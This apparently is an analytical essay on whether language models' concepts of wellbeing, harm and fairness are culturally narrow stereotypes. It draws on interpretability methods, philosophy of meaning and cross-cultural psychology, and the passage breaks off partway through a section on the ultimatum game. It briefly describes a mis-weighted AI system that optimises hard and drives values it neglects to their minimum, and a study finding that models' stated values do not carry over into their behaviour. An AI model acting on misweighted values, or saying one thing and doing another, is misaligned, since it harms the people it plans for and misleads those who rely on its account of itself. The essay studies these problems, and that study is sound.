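# Cultural Stereotypes in Language Models' Concepts of Human Values

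## What would it mean for a model's concept of a value to be a bundle of stereotypes?

Large language models learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Their developers want them to promote wellbeing, avoid harm and be fair, and users ask them questions that involve the same values. In both cases, a model needs some way to sort the cases that fit a value word from those that don't, such as lives that are going well from lives that aren't. Whatever does this sorting, in a person or a model, is a value concept. People in different societies sometimes sort the same cases differently, and some societies supply much more of the training text than others. So it is an open question whose concept a model learns, or whether it learns much more than a set of associations common in one part of the world.

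Suppose a forty-year-old man describes his life to a model and asks whether it is going well. He is in good health and lives with his parents in the town where he was born. He runs the family shop, which he didn't choose but took over because his father no longer could. The neighbours respect him, and he sits on the committee of the local temple. He has not had a holiday or a hobby in ten years. The model might answer that he has given up too much, and suggest that he set limits with his family and find out what he wants. Or it might answer that his family and much of the town rely on him, and that being relied on is most of what makes a life good.

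Many people would find one of those answers obvious, but they would disagree about which one. *Contributing to Overall Life Satisfaction* describes four surveys of what predicts how satisfied people are with their lives. The main predictor was satisfaction with leisure in the three German surveys and satisfaction with family in the Chinese one. These surveys cover only two countries, but they show that the disagreement is not merely hypothetical.

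### How a model gets a concept out of text

A model learns its concept of wellbeing by predicting text, without being given a definition. In the main stage of training, the model is given a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that came next in the text slightly more probable, and repeats this over an enormous corpus. According to the distributional hypothesis, this could teach a model about meaning because the contexts in which a word appears carry most of what it means. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard slogan, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps."

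Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, worked out part of the mathematics of how models learn concepts. They start with a table that records which words follow which contexts, centre its entries, and use a standard technique called singular value decomposition to break it into patterns, ranked by how much of the table each one accounts for. A model trained on next-token prediction never builds this table, but it learns to encode concepts along these patterns, starting with the largest.

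This is a problem for value words, because nothing in the procedure separates a word's meaning from the habits of the people who happened to write about it. If "fulfilled" follows stories about leaving a job to travel more often than stories about moving home to nurse a grandmother, a model will learn that association too. Models also train on heavily English-centric data, as Qian and Scherrer (2026) note in *Language Defaults Before Content*. Even psychological research on wellbeing has mostly favoured individually oriented conceptions of happiness since the 1980s, an observation that led to *Happiness Meanders*, a dataset covering 48 countries.

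But the same procedure could also produce something better. Illness and terror are associated with lives going badly in almost everyone's writing, and a model could learn this as a pattern that writers share. A model could also learn that "a good life" is associated with different things in different settings, and use the setting to tell which ones apply. Training could produce any of these results, so one has to examine the models to find out what they learned.

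### Reading and changing a concept inside a model

A model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model that Qian and Scherrer studied, has 34 layers, and each activation has 2,560 numbers. One can treat an activation as a point in a space with 2,560 dimensions, and most of the methods below use geometry in that space.

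The simplest of them is a concept direction. Collect texts that express a concept and texts that lack or oppose it, record the activation $h$ for each, and subtract one average from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(x_i^{+}) \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} h(x_j^{-})$$

Here $x^{+}$ are the $N$ texts with the concept and $x^{-}$ are the $M$ texts without it. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses 50 of each. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) uses a thousand of each, and builds directions for 1,036 concepts from about two million stories that two language models wrote for the purpose.

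A label such as "wellbeing" doesn't determine a direction on its own, because the direction also depends on what the formula subtracts. Scherbakov and colleagues give the example of calm. If a researcher subtracts the average of many other emotions, most of them unpleasant, the result mostly tracks pleasant versus unpleasant. To get a direction for calm versus anxious, the researcher has to choose anxiety as the contrast. Similarly, one researcher may contrast thriving people with lonely people, while another contrasts them with people stuck in jobs they hate. Both will call the result a wellbeing direction, though each has built a view of wellbeing into it by choosing the contrast.

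Small samples are also a problem. With eight stories a side, the directions in that study separated new stories quite well, but two directions built from different sets of eight stories agreed only weakly, with a cosine similarity of 0.39 to 0.47 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). The concepts that needed the most stories included every pair in the study's honour, shame and face category, probably because stories about the two poles share so much vocabulary. Cross-cultural researchers would care about concepts like these.

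A linear probe starts from the same labelled activations but trains a classifier on them. It learns a weight for each number in the activation, and the weighted total $w^{\top}h$ is its score for the concept. The usual measure of success, AUROC, is the chance that a text with the concept scores above a text without it, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Steering goes the other way and changes the model's activations while it writes:

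$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Scherbakov and colleagues asked a Llama model for a short post on whether people can change their economic circumstances. Unsteered, the model wrote that hard work, determination and access to opportunity make it possible. With a push towards helplessness it wrote that people born into poverty rarely rise above it.

An accurate probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared a range of directions in three models, from the plain difference of means to one that corrects for how widely activations vary within each class. They tested truthfulness and sentiment, and in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that best detected the concept was not the one that best changed behaviour. A probe can rely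 on anything that correlates with its target, so a wellbeing probe trained on American magazine articles might do very well by detecting mentions of yoga.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't need a concept chosen in advance. An SAE is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features out of a large stock of them:

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_{f} a_f\, d_f, \qquad a_f \ge 0$$

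Each feature $f$ has a fixed direction $d_f$, the number $a_f$ measures how strongly the feature is active, and $b$ is a constant. For any one activation, nearly all the $a_f$ are zero. As Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, training penalises both the gap between $\hat{h}$ and the real activation and the total size of the $a_f$. Without the second penalty, the SAE could copy activations without separating them into distinct features.

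The features come without names, so researchers label each one by collecting the texts on which it is most active and often asking a language model what they have in common. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval et al., 2025) describes this process. The labels are therefore interpretations, and if the labelling model has a culturally narrow idea of "self-care", the label will reflect it. The sum $\hat{h}$ is also never exact, and tests that work on features cannot detect what it leaves out. These omissions can matter. Qian and Scherrer found a signal in the middle layers that pushes a model towards writing in English. It acted like a single direction when they intervened on it, but no set of SAE features reproduced the effect.

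### Stereotypes of people and stereotypes of good lives

In everyday speech, calling something a stereotype is a criticism. Beeghly (2015), in *What is a Stereotype?*, defends a descriptive use of the word that doesn't imply that a stereotype is false or wrong, and this use is the helpful one for studying models. A stereotype is a set of features that someone considers typical of a group or category and applies to its members whether or not they have them. The category doesn't have to be a group of people. The philosopher Hilary Putnam spoke of stereotypes of tigers and gold, and the Oxford English Dictionary's definition covers a "type of person or thing".

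A model can stereotype in two largely unrelated ways. It can hold a stereotype about a group, such as that Chinese people put family first, and apply it to a Chinese user who does not. The stereotype can also be part of the model's concept of a value, such as its category of "lives that go well". A model that rates the shopkeeper's life lower because he has no hobbies is judging it by the features of a typical good life somewhere else, when his life is good or bad for other reasons. The model can do this without any belief about his nationality, so an audit for insulting generalisations about nations would not detect the problem.

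Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, add a useful piece of machinery. On their account, what comes to mind about a group $G$ is whatever sets it apart from a comparison group, which they measure with the ratio

$$\frac{\Pr(t \mid G)}{\Pr(t \mid -G)}$$

for a type $t$, where $-G$ is the comparison group. People think of Florida's residents as elderly because the over-65s are more common there than in the rest of the United States, although only about 17% of Floridians are over 65.

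The same comparison can be made for texts about good lives. In a hypothetical example, 80% of these texts mention health both in one culture and elsewhere, while 30% mention personal growth in that culture and 10% do elsewhere. Health then has a ratio of 1 and personal growth a ratio of 3. A picture of that culture's idea of wellbeing based on what is distinctive would emphasize personal growth and could omit health. Researchers can make the same mistake by accident. Subtracting the average activation for Chinese texts about good lives from the average for American ones cancels whatever the two have in common, so the resulting direction will look purely cultural regardless of what the model represents.

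### Three hypotheses about what a model has learned

The bundle hypothesis is that a model's concept of a value is only a weighted set of associations typical of one culture. In practice, the suspected culture is usually that of WEIRD societies (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), where most psychology samples come from. The shared-core hypothesis is that the concept has a part common to all cultures, with local associations added. People have something like this shared core. *Relational Well‐Being in Non‐WEIRD Societies* argues that cultures differ mainly in how much they emphasize the individual and relational sides of a good life, not in having separate models of it. The culture-indexed hypothesis is that the model holds several cultures' versions of the concept and selects one by context.

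They predict different things.

| Test | Bundle | Shared core | Culture-indexed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a concept direction from texts in one language and use it in another | It transfers, and sorts cases as the source culture would | It transfers, and agrees with local people on the cases the core covers | It transfers badly where the two cultures' judgments differ |
| Remove the culture-specific features | Hardly anything remains that sorts cases | Clear cases still come out right for every culture | One culture's version breaks and the others keep working |
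| Present an unfamiliar case | The verdict follows resemblance to one culture's typical case | Verdicts hold steady on the core and vary on the rest | The verdict changes with cultural cues, and falls back on a default without them |

The hypotheses aren't fully exclusive, since a model could have a core and select only the local additions by context. The bundle hypothesis is the easiest to refute because it reduces the concept to stereotypes alone.

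Transfer between languages is the easiest test to run, but its results are also the easiest to misread. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared sentiment directions from single languages with a multilingual one in three models, and reported cosine similarities of roughly 0.94 or higher, even for Javanese. Scherbakov and colleagues left one of five languages out when building each direction, then tested on the missing language, and got a median AUROC of 0.997 to 0.999. Both results are consistent with a shared core, but also with a single parochial concept that the model applies in every language. In the second study, high transfer was almost certain because the same two language models wrote all the stories from setups in English. Mandarin stories written this way can test whether a direction works in Mandarin, but they reveal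 very little about people in China.

To distinguish the bundle from the core, we would need to check whether the transferred direction matches local people's judgments about local cases, and hardly anyone has done this. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) still lists as an open question whether a steering direction taken from English text works at all when the prompt is in another language. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested whether models' scores on a moral questionnaire predict their verdicts in six languages. Care, the most plausible candidate for a universal concern, did not significantly predict verdicts in any of them, and the links that did appear differed by language. This is some behavioural evidence against a shared core, but it isn't strong, because the questionnaire scores may miss whatever drives the verdicts.

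The removal test sets the chosen $a_f$ to zero and puts the rebuilt activation back into the model. It could use the features that *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found, many of which are interpretable and tied to particular languages, mostly in the middle and late layers. It is unclear whether any of them carry a culture's ideas rather than its grammar. Languages also don't match cultures one to one, since people speak Spanish in both Madrid and Lima, and much of Nigerian life goes on in English. Because an SAE misses part of the activation, a concept that survives the removal might have a core, or it might retain cultural content that the features never captured. This ambiguity makes the decomposition of moral directions into features, which researchers have begun to attempt, less conclusive.

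Unfamiliar cases are the best of the three tests because memorised associations don't cover them. A monk under a vow of silence is unfamiliar to most people but not to a model that has read about monasteries, so a test case has to combine features in a way that the training text seldom does. Testing the culture-indexed hypothesis also requires checking whether the model falls back on a default when cultural cues are missing. Qian and Scherrer's work on the choice of output language shows that such a mechanism is possible, though nobody has shown that values work this way. In Gemma, a default towards English appears around layers 15 and 16, the content appears one layer later, and a specific other language appears only around layer 24.

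### Two lives

In an invented example, we can describe two lives by four features, marking each feature 1 if present and 0 if absent, and treat a value concept as a set of weights, one for each feature. A life's rating is the sum of the weights of the features it has.

| | Health | Family duty | Personal choice | Leisure | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | | |
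| Life B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | | |
| First concept's weights | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Second concept's weights | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Life B is roughly the shopkeeper's. Both concepts give health the same positive weight, yet they rank the two lives in opposite order. Since both people are healthy, the ranking depends on whether choice and leisure together outweigh duty (0.9 against 0.1 for the first concept, 0.2 against 0.6 for the second). A core made of health alone would score the two lives as a tie, so a shared core can be real and still settle nothing in the cases people argue about.

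If a model only describes lives, the damage is limited. The shopkeeper can read that he has given up too much, disagree, and go back to work. A system can do more damage when it acts on its concept, say by planning a family's week or dividing a welfare budget. If the system has one unit of effort and can raise any of the four features equally easily, the best plan under the first concept is to put all the effort into personal choice. Somebody with the second concept gets 0.2 from that plan, when 0.6 was possible. Health gets nothing under either concept, even though both value it at 0.4, because it is never the top item. With diminishing returns, the best plan would spread the effort out more but still favour the feature with the heaviest weight.

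Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove a general version. In their model, the system values every attribute that humans value, and more of each is always better, but the system may trade them off at different rates. For example, humans might rank outcomes by $2a + b$ and the system by $a + 2b$. For any outcome where no attribute can rise without another falling, however low humans rate it, some system of this kind would steer the world there if it optimised hard enough. Their example is a restaurant system that values both meals served and customer satisfaction, and ends up serving as many meals as possible to customers who hate them. The theorem shows that such systems are possible, but not how likely training is to produce one.

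A weight of zero is worse than a low one. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied goals that omit some of what people care about, in a world where resources are limited and every attribute uses some of them. They showed that if the optimisation settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. A system with the second concept would eventually take all of the shopkeeper's remaining leisure, only because the time is useful for something else.

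Asking a model what it values may not be enough to reveal such weights. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) found that, across 4,941 scenarios, the values models stated did not reliably carry over into the dialogue they then wrote, even when they reasoned explicitly first. A fair-minded paragraph about family duty is therefore weak evidence of how a model will act when it manages a family's calendar.

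## Is there reason to expect one shared concept of a value?

A shared core would be more plausible if some influence led people from different societies, and models trained on their writing, to the same concept. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people want, have proposed such an influence. For decades, philosophers have debated the related question of whether people who apply a word like "good" to different things can still mean the same thing by it.

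### Natural abstractions

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that many kinds of learner, human or artificial, end up with roughly the same high-level concepts because of how the world is structured. The alignment researcher John Wentworth split it into three claims in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). The first is that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information about the system that is relevant far away from it. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought. The third is that a wide variety of learners will find and use roughly the same summaries.

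One of Wentworth's examples is a box of balls that bounce without losing energy. Tiny uncertainties about how the balls started soon grow until nobody can predict where any of them is, but the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay fixed. Anyone predicting the box's behavior from outside will end up using those three quantities, because nothing else about the balls stays useful for long.

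In an earlier essay, *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth made a similar argument about trees. A computer that simulated every molecule in a forest could predict the forest without having the concept of a tree. Neural networks can't track that much detail, so they need summaries, and in some of them a single neuron or direction responds to trees. Wentworth suggested that humans have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns, so a good summary of humans would include what they value. He guessed that there was about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple representation of human values, and about a 10% chance that this would lead to an aligned AI in the short term.

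Wentworth has since narrowed his claim to the inputs to human values, meaning the things people care about, such as trees and other people. He still holds that these are natural abstractions, but he is agnostic about the values themselves. This version gives much less support to a shared core. In the example of the two lives, everybody would share the same four features (health, family duty, personal choice and leisure), but the weights could differ from person to person.

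### When a concept must translate

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a theorem about when a concept in one mind must have a counterpart in another, and they mention humans from different cultures as one case of interest. Suppose Alice and Bob both model the same two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each of them explains the observations with a latent, a variable that neither observes directly. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the observations, and that each person's latent $\Lambda$ accounts for everything the two observations have to do with each other:

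$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

Alice's latent is "natural" if it also meets a second condition, that either observation alone is enough to work it out:

$$H(\Lambda^A \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda^A \mid X_2) = 0$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the latent after seeing one observation. Temperature is the standard example. Two separated portions of a gas at equilibrium have only their temperature in common, and one can measure it from either portion.

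If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent determines it, whatever concepts Bob uses. Either observation reveals Alice's latent, so it is information the observations share, and Bob's latent must contain all the information they share. No weaker condition would guarantee this, because Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his latent, and Alice's latent would then translate only if that observation determined it. Wentworth and Lorell also show that the result holds approximately when the conditions hold only approximately.

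For values, the result depends on which observations one starts with. Suppose a library pools the writing of two societies, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ are two long texts by members of the same society. If the texts resemble each other only because their authors share a society, and either text is enough to identify that society, then the natural latent is the society. Any learner that explains the resemblance must distinguish the two societies. Beliefs about good lives that both societies share are the same for every pair of texts, so they explain none of the resemblance.

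Now let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two descriptions of the same person's life. One observer reports the person's health and leisure, and the other reports health and family duty. If these three features vary independently from person to person, then by the same theorem the natural latent is health, the only feature the two descriptions share.

Most of a language model's training text is probably closer to the library, because people from two societies seldom describe the same life. This gives some reason to expect a model to represent whose idea of a good life a text expresses, as the culture-indexed hypothesis requires, although a model could represent this without using it to judge whether a life is good. The theorem supports fewer conclusions about people, because it guarantees nothing when two people do not predict the same observations. People who grew up in different societies may well predict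 different ones, since they have seen different lives praised for different reasons.

### Near and distant cultures

Harwood (2024) argues in *Abstractions are not Natural* that learners converge on the same concepts almost entirely because the learners themselves are similar. The usual reply is that enough data will overwhelm most differences between learners. This works for trees, which exist whatever anyone writes about them, but less well for values, because a language model's data about values consists of things people wrote. If a model's concept of a good life matches its users' concept, this may simply be because it learned from them.

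Cultural differences pose a more specific problem for the hypothesis. Wentworth's rough check for a natural abstraction is whether people can usually pick up the concept from a few examples, without a definition. Values pass this check fairly well among people who share a culture. Someone who hears three stories about good neighbours can usually say whether a fourth person is one. The guesses get worse as cultural distance grows. Psychologists would have to establish how much worse, but any failure is a problem for the strong form of the hypothesis. Two humans from distant societies are far more alike than a human and a neural network, so if the humans don't form the same concept, there is little reason to expect the network to.

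One response is that people can lack a concept only because they lack the data. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but will recognise it as a distinct thing when it falls. Similarly, a person raised without any duties to dead ancestors might understand such duties well after a year in a village where people take them seriously. This response is plausible, and it suggests that there is a limited set of concepts that any human could learn, and that each society has adopted some of them. That is a weaker conclusion than that everyone shares a single concept. A model that had read enough could learn the whole set, but it would still need some way to choose from it.

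Text may also be a poor guide to what people want, a problem Wentworth raises in *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025). The essay distinguishes what people yearn for when they imagine it from "Goodness", which it describes as the messages people spread about what others should value. Some of these messages, such as the rule against stealing, would help almost any society. Others, such as respect for one's elders, look suspiciously convenient for parents and teachers. A language model is trained on an enormous number of these messages and can learn what people yearn for only from what they write. So it could learn one society's messages very well and still learn little about what that society's members want.

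A commenter objected that the distinction isn't so clear, giving the example of a twelve-year-old girl who has learned from older teenagers and celebrities that a certain outfit is wonderful. She got the idea from other people, but her enthusiasm is real. Wentworth accepted that a message becomes part of someone's values once it triggers the feeling by itself. This seems right, and it makes a shared concept less likely, because societies that spread different messages will differ in what their members really value as well as in how they talk about values.

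### How much would the common minimum decide?

Another reply is that the most natural concept of human values is only the minimum that different value systems have in common, and that learners from anywhere could converge on it. Whether this would help depends on how many decisions that minimum could settle.

We can roughly calculate how often the two concepts from the example of the two lives agree. If each of the four features in that example is either present or absent, there are 16 possible lives and 120 pairs to compare. The two concepts rank 76 of these pairs the same way, but in 57 of those 76, one life has everything the other has and something extra. In 55 of the 120 pairs, each life has something the other lacks, so choosing between them involves a trade-off. The concepts rank only 19 of these 55 pairs the same way and rank 24 in opposite orders. In the remaining 12, the lives score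 equally under one of the concepts.

Different weights would give different numbers, but adding a third society can only remove pairs from the set on which the societies agree. Adding a hundred could leave little more than the pairs in which one life has every advantage.

A minimum like this is more useful for ruling plans out than for choosing them. A system could use it to reject any plan that makes people ill and gives them nothing in return, but not to plan the shopkeeper's week. It would also be dangerous as the only goal, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about omitted attributes would apply to everything outside the minimum.

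### Water, gold and wellbeing

All of this treats a concept as something inside a learner, but Hilary Putnam argued that much of a word's meaning lies outside the learner. Putnam (1973) imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes and taps looks and tastes like water but is a different chemical, XYZ. Visitors from Earth would at first assume that "water" meant the same thing there, then correct themselves when they learned the chemistry. Putnam argued that the word had different meanings on the two planets even in 1750, when nobody on either could have told the liquids apart. As Middlebury Prism's *What is the meaning of “meaning”?* explains, he concluded that the meaning of most words combines a stereotype in people's heads with the set of things the word applies to, which is outside them.

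If value words worked like this, the bundle hypothesis would be much less worrying. A model might have a narrow, American stereotype of wellbeing, but it would be a stereotype of the same thing everyone else calls wellbeing. Further inquiry could correct it, as chemistry corrected people's beliefs about water.

The rescue works only if wellbeing has a nature that inquiry can discover, as water does. Some philosophers think it does, and the argument over Moral Twin Earth below is partly about whether they can be right. Experts also help. Putnam pointed out that most people can't tell gold from things that look like it, but their word still refers to gold because they rely on others who can. It is much less clear who the shopkeeper could rely on to identify wellbeing. His doctor, priest and mother might all claim to be able to, and they might disagree.

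Even if these conditions hold, Putnam's argument is about what a word refers to, while a model acts on how it sorts cases. A thirsty person in 1750 would have accepted a glass of XYZ as water. Similarly, a model with a parochial stereotype of wellbeing would keep giving parochial advice even if its word "wellbeing" referred to exactly the right thing. Putnam's account does explain how that advice could be mistaken rather than merely foreign.

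### Moral Twin Earth

The philosopher Richard Boyd extended this kind of account to moral words. He held that "good" refers to whatever property regulates people's use of the word through the right sort of causal links. He suggested that this property is a cluster of things that meet human needs, such as love, friendship, health and control over one's life. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons replied in the early 1990s with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth.

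Väyrynen describes the thought experiment in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*. People on Earth call an act good when it maximises overall happiness, while people on Moral Twin Earth call an act good when they can will it as a universal law. Otherwise the word works the same way on both planets. People use it to reason about wellbeing, tend to do what they call good, and regard it as especially important in deciding what to do. Suppose somebody kills an innocent person to save many lives. A visitor from Earth calls this good, and a local replies that it is not. Boyd's theory seems to imply that they are talking about different properties, as speakers on Earth and Twin Earth are when they discuss "water". Horgan and Timmons think the visitor and the local are clearly talking about the same thing and disagreeing about it.

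If Horgan and Timmons are right, Putnam's argument doesn't work for "good". But their example also suggests that two communities can share the core of a concept without sharing any rule for which cases it covers. Both use the word to guide choices and to justify praise and resentment. A language model could learn this use from the many arguments in its training text. It could learn that calling a rule unfair is a demand to change it, and still draw all its examples of unfairness from one country.

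Moral realists, who hold that there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, have several replies. Väyrynen's depends on a condition in Boyd's theory that critics tend to miss. Roughly, people's word "good" refers to goodness only if at least some of them can learn about it fairly reliably, so that their beliefs get closer to the truth as they reason. If the two communities' beliefs would converge in the long run, the same property probably regulated both uses of the word all along, and the communities merely had competing theories of it.

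If the two communities would never converge, even without bias or self-interest, something else must differ between them. Perhaps "good" doesn't play the same role in both, or one community started with beliefs too far from the truth, or one reasons less reliably. Väyrynen argues that in any of these cases it is no longer clear that they mean the same by "good", and the objection needs this to be clear. Merli (2002), in *Return to Moral Twin Earth*, similarly argues that the example is underdescribed and stops being convincing when someone fills in the details. Horgan and Timmons have not been persuaded. In *Copping out on moral twin earth* (2000), they replied to another realist, David Copp, that such defences only show how serious the problem is.

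Väyrynen's reply seems to me the right shape for "good", but it makes sharing a concept depend on where people's reasoning would eventually lead.

A model trained on text learns what people have concluded so far, including their biases and self-interest, so it could contain several incompatible versions of goodness even if moral realists are right. Boyd's theory also allows for a more lasting split. Väyrynen notes that Boyd accepted that if two communities developed incommensurable ways of achieving human flourishing, "good" might refer partly to each.

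Sean Holland extended the argument of Horgan and Timmons to theories that define moral value by how people respond to things. In *Problems for moral twin earth arguments*, Gert (2006) argues that the extension fails against similar theories of more basic notions, such as harm and benefit, and that one could build the rest of morality from these. If Gert is right, a model's concept of harm is a better place to look for a shared core than its concept of moral goodness.

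### Thick concepts

Calling something "cruel" tells us much more about it than calling it "good" or "right". In 1985 Bernard Williams called ethical concepts like this "thick". Other examples are courage, treachery and gratitude. Facts constrain how people apply these concepts, since a person has to do or want something fairly specific to be cruel, but applying them usually also involves praise or blame. Philosophers disagree about whether the description and the evaluation can be separated.

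R. M. Hare thought that the descriptive part of a concept like cruelty can be separated from the attitude it expresses. On this view, "cruel" means something like "causes suffering willingly", with condemnation added, so a society that admired cruelty could share the description and reverse the attitude. John McDowell doubted that there has to be a description that picks out the same cases. A teacher who reads out a pupil's bad marks, a man who leaves a dog tied up all day and a friend who tells the truth at the worst moment may all be cruel, while a surgeon who causes far more pain is not. According to McDowell, an outsider who didn't understand why people care about cruelty might see nothing these cases have in common, and so be unable to predict which new ones would count. Williams was sympathetic to this, but held that an outsider can learn to apply a society's concepts by imagining things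 from its point of view, without adopting its values.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued against McDowell that examples of cruelty must share some pattern, because children learn "cruel" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new ones. Their argument is stronger now that neural networks routinely learn patterns that nobody can put into words. A pattern that no philosopher could describe might still exist as a direction in a model's activations.

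Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka proposed an analysis between these views. On their account, someone who calls a distribution just is saying that it is good because it has some properties of a certain general kind, without specifying which ones. The descriptive part of the concept limits the kind of property, but deciding which properties of that kind count requires an evaluation. Two societies could agree that fairness concerns who gets what but disagree about whether to decide this by need, effort or seniority.

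If a value concept's description can be separated from its evaluation, cultures could share a core. A model would represent the description of cruelty once and add each culture's attitude separately. One could test this by checking whether the same direction picks out both texts that approve of a cruel act and texts that condemn it. If the two parts can't be separated, a change in what people value also changes which cases the word covers. The model would then need a version of the concept for each point of view, and would have to do roughly what Williams's imaginative outsider does. That would count against the bundle hypothesis, because a fixed list of one culture's typical features would fail on new cases even within that culture. Elstein and Hurka's account predicts a shared core with gaps that each society fills differently.

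### Which hypothesis the arguments favour

| Argument | Favours | Left to evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Natural abstractions, applied to values themselves | Shared core | Whether a model's concept matches judgments in distant societies |
| Natural latents in text pooled from several societies | Culture-indexed | Whether the model uses what it knows about the society when it judges |
| The common minimum | A thin shared core | How many real decisions the minimum settles |
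| Putnam on stereotypes | None of the three, though it would make a bundle correctable | Whether wellbeing has a nature that people could discover |
| Moral Twin Earth | Culture-indexed, with a shared role for the word | Whether communities that differ would converge on reflection |
| Thick concepts, if separable | Shared core | Whether the description stays fixed when the attitude changes |
| Thick concepts, if inseparable | Culture-indexed | Whether the model applies a culture's concept to new cases as its members do |

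No argument here predicts the bundle hypothesis. The best case for it is the practical one that a model may have been trained on too little text from most societies to learn anything else, however natural the alternatives are. Models do learn more than a crude sense of what is moral. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found that three models, learning only from the statistics of text, represent several moral concerns, such as care and sanctity, along distinct but related directions, though such a structure could still belong to one culture.

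The evidence across languages is mixed. In one comparison, *One Model, Many Morals* found that moral concerns affected a model's verdicts in the same way in English, Russian and Chinese. Care and fairness made the model more permissive, while loyalty, authority and sanctity made it less so. This shared pattern largely disappeared with dilemmas that people had annotated separately in each language. The agreement in the first comparison might therefore come from the model or the test materials rather than from anything that speakers of the three languages share.

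## Do people in different societies mean the same by wellbeing, harm and fairness?

A model's concept of fairness is parochial only if people elsewhere have a different one. That is hard to establish, because people who share a concept can still disagree about a case. Suppose two villagers argue over whether a fisherman was right to keep most of the catch. They may have different concepts of fairness, or one of them may believe the fisherman did most of the work, or regard the crew as a family in which nobody keeps count. Psychologists have found large differences between societies in how people share, blame and describe a good life, and much of their debate is about whether those differences come from different concepts or from different beliefs about the situation.

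### The WEIRD argument

Most of what psychologists know about people comes from a small part of the world. *The Weirdest People in the World* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) cites a survey of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, which found that 96% of subjects came from Western industrialised countries, which had 12% of the world's population. An American was about 300 times as likely to take part in one of these studies as someone from outside the West. In the main journal of social psychology, two-thirds of the American samples consisted only of psychology undergraduates.

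The paper's more surprising claim is that WEIRD people are often at one end of the human range, which makes a narrow sample a bigger problem. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. In the 1960s, researchers measured how much longer one line had to be before people in 16 societies judged the two equal. For American undergraduates it had to be about a fifth longer, more than for any other group. San foragers in the Kalahari needed no difference, so they did not experience the illusion.

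Another of the paper's examples involves stereotypes in almost the same sense as this report. For American undergraduates, a robin is a typical bird because it looks like many other birds. For Itza Maya villagers, the wild turkey is typical because it matters so much in their culture, although it doesn't look much like other birds. Nobody suggests that either group doubts that both are birds. Two societies can therefore have different stereotypes of a category and still agree about what belongs in it.

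Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan expect a full count to show that human similarities outnumber the differences. They list some similarities that researchers have found in both small-scale and industrial societies, such as a rough sense of quantity and the recognition of basic facial expressions. They left personal values and levels of happiness out of their review because psychologists already expected those to vary. Their evidence bears on fairness and moral reasoning, which many researchers had assumed to be much the same everywhere.

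Medin and Bennis replied that WEIRD people may look extreme because psychologists designed the tests around them. Researchers knew what their students cared about and which experiments would produce strong effects in them, then took those experiments abroad. Medin and Bennis argue that if Chinese rice farmers had founded psychology by studying their neighbours, the rice farmers would now be the outliers. This is a good objection to the claim that Westerners are unusual, but a weaker one to the claim that populations differ, because a test can exaggerate one group's score only if the groups respond to it differently.

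*Psychology's WEIRD Problems* (Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs, 2023) extends the criticism to theories, methods and institutions. Psychologists tend to assume that explanations should refer to processes inside an individual and that findings should hold for all humans. Their experiments also resemble school tests, in which a researcher sets problems and a participant solves them. Recruiting subjects from more countries would not fix these problems with psychology's assumptions and methods.

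Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development shows how the design of a scale can shape its results. He ranked moral reasoning in stages, with reasoning from abstract principles at the top. People in collectivist cultures more often gave conventional arguments, so they scored lower. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* describes two explanations. One, which Kohlberg accepted, is that life in those societies holds back moral development. The other is that the scale treats a Western way of justifying judgments as the goal for everyone. More data collected with the same scale could not decide between them.

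### Fairness with money and strangers

The best-known evidence on fairness comes from the ultimatum game. A proposer receives a sum of money and offers part of it to a responder, who doesn't know who the proposer is. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed, and otherwise neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible. Students rarely play this way. They most often offer half, and they refuse offers of 20% about half the time.

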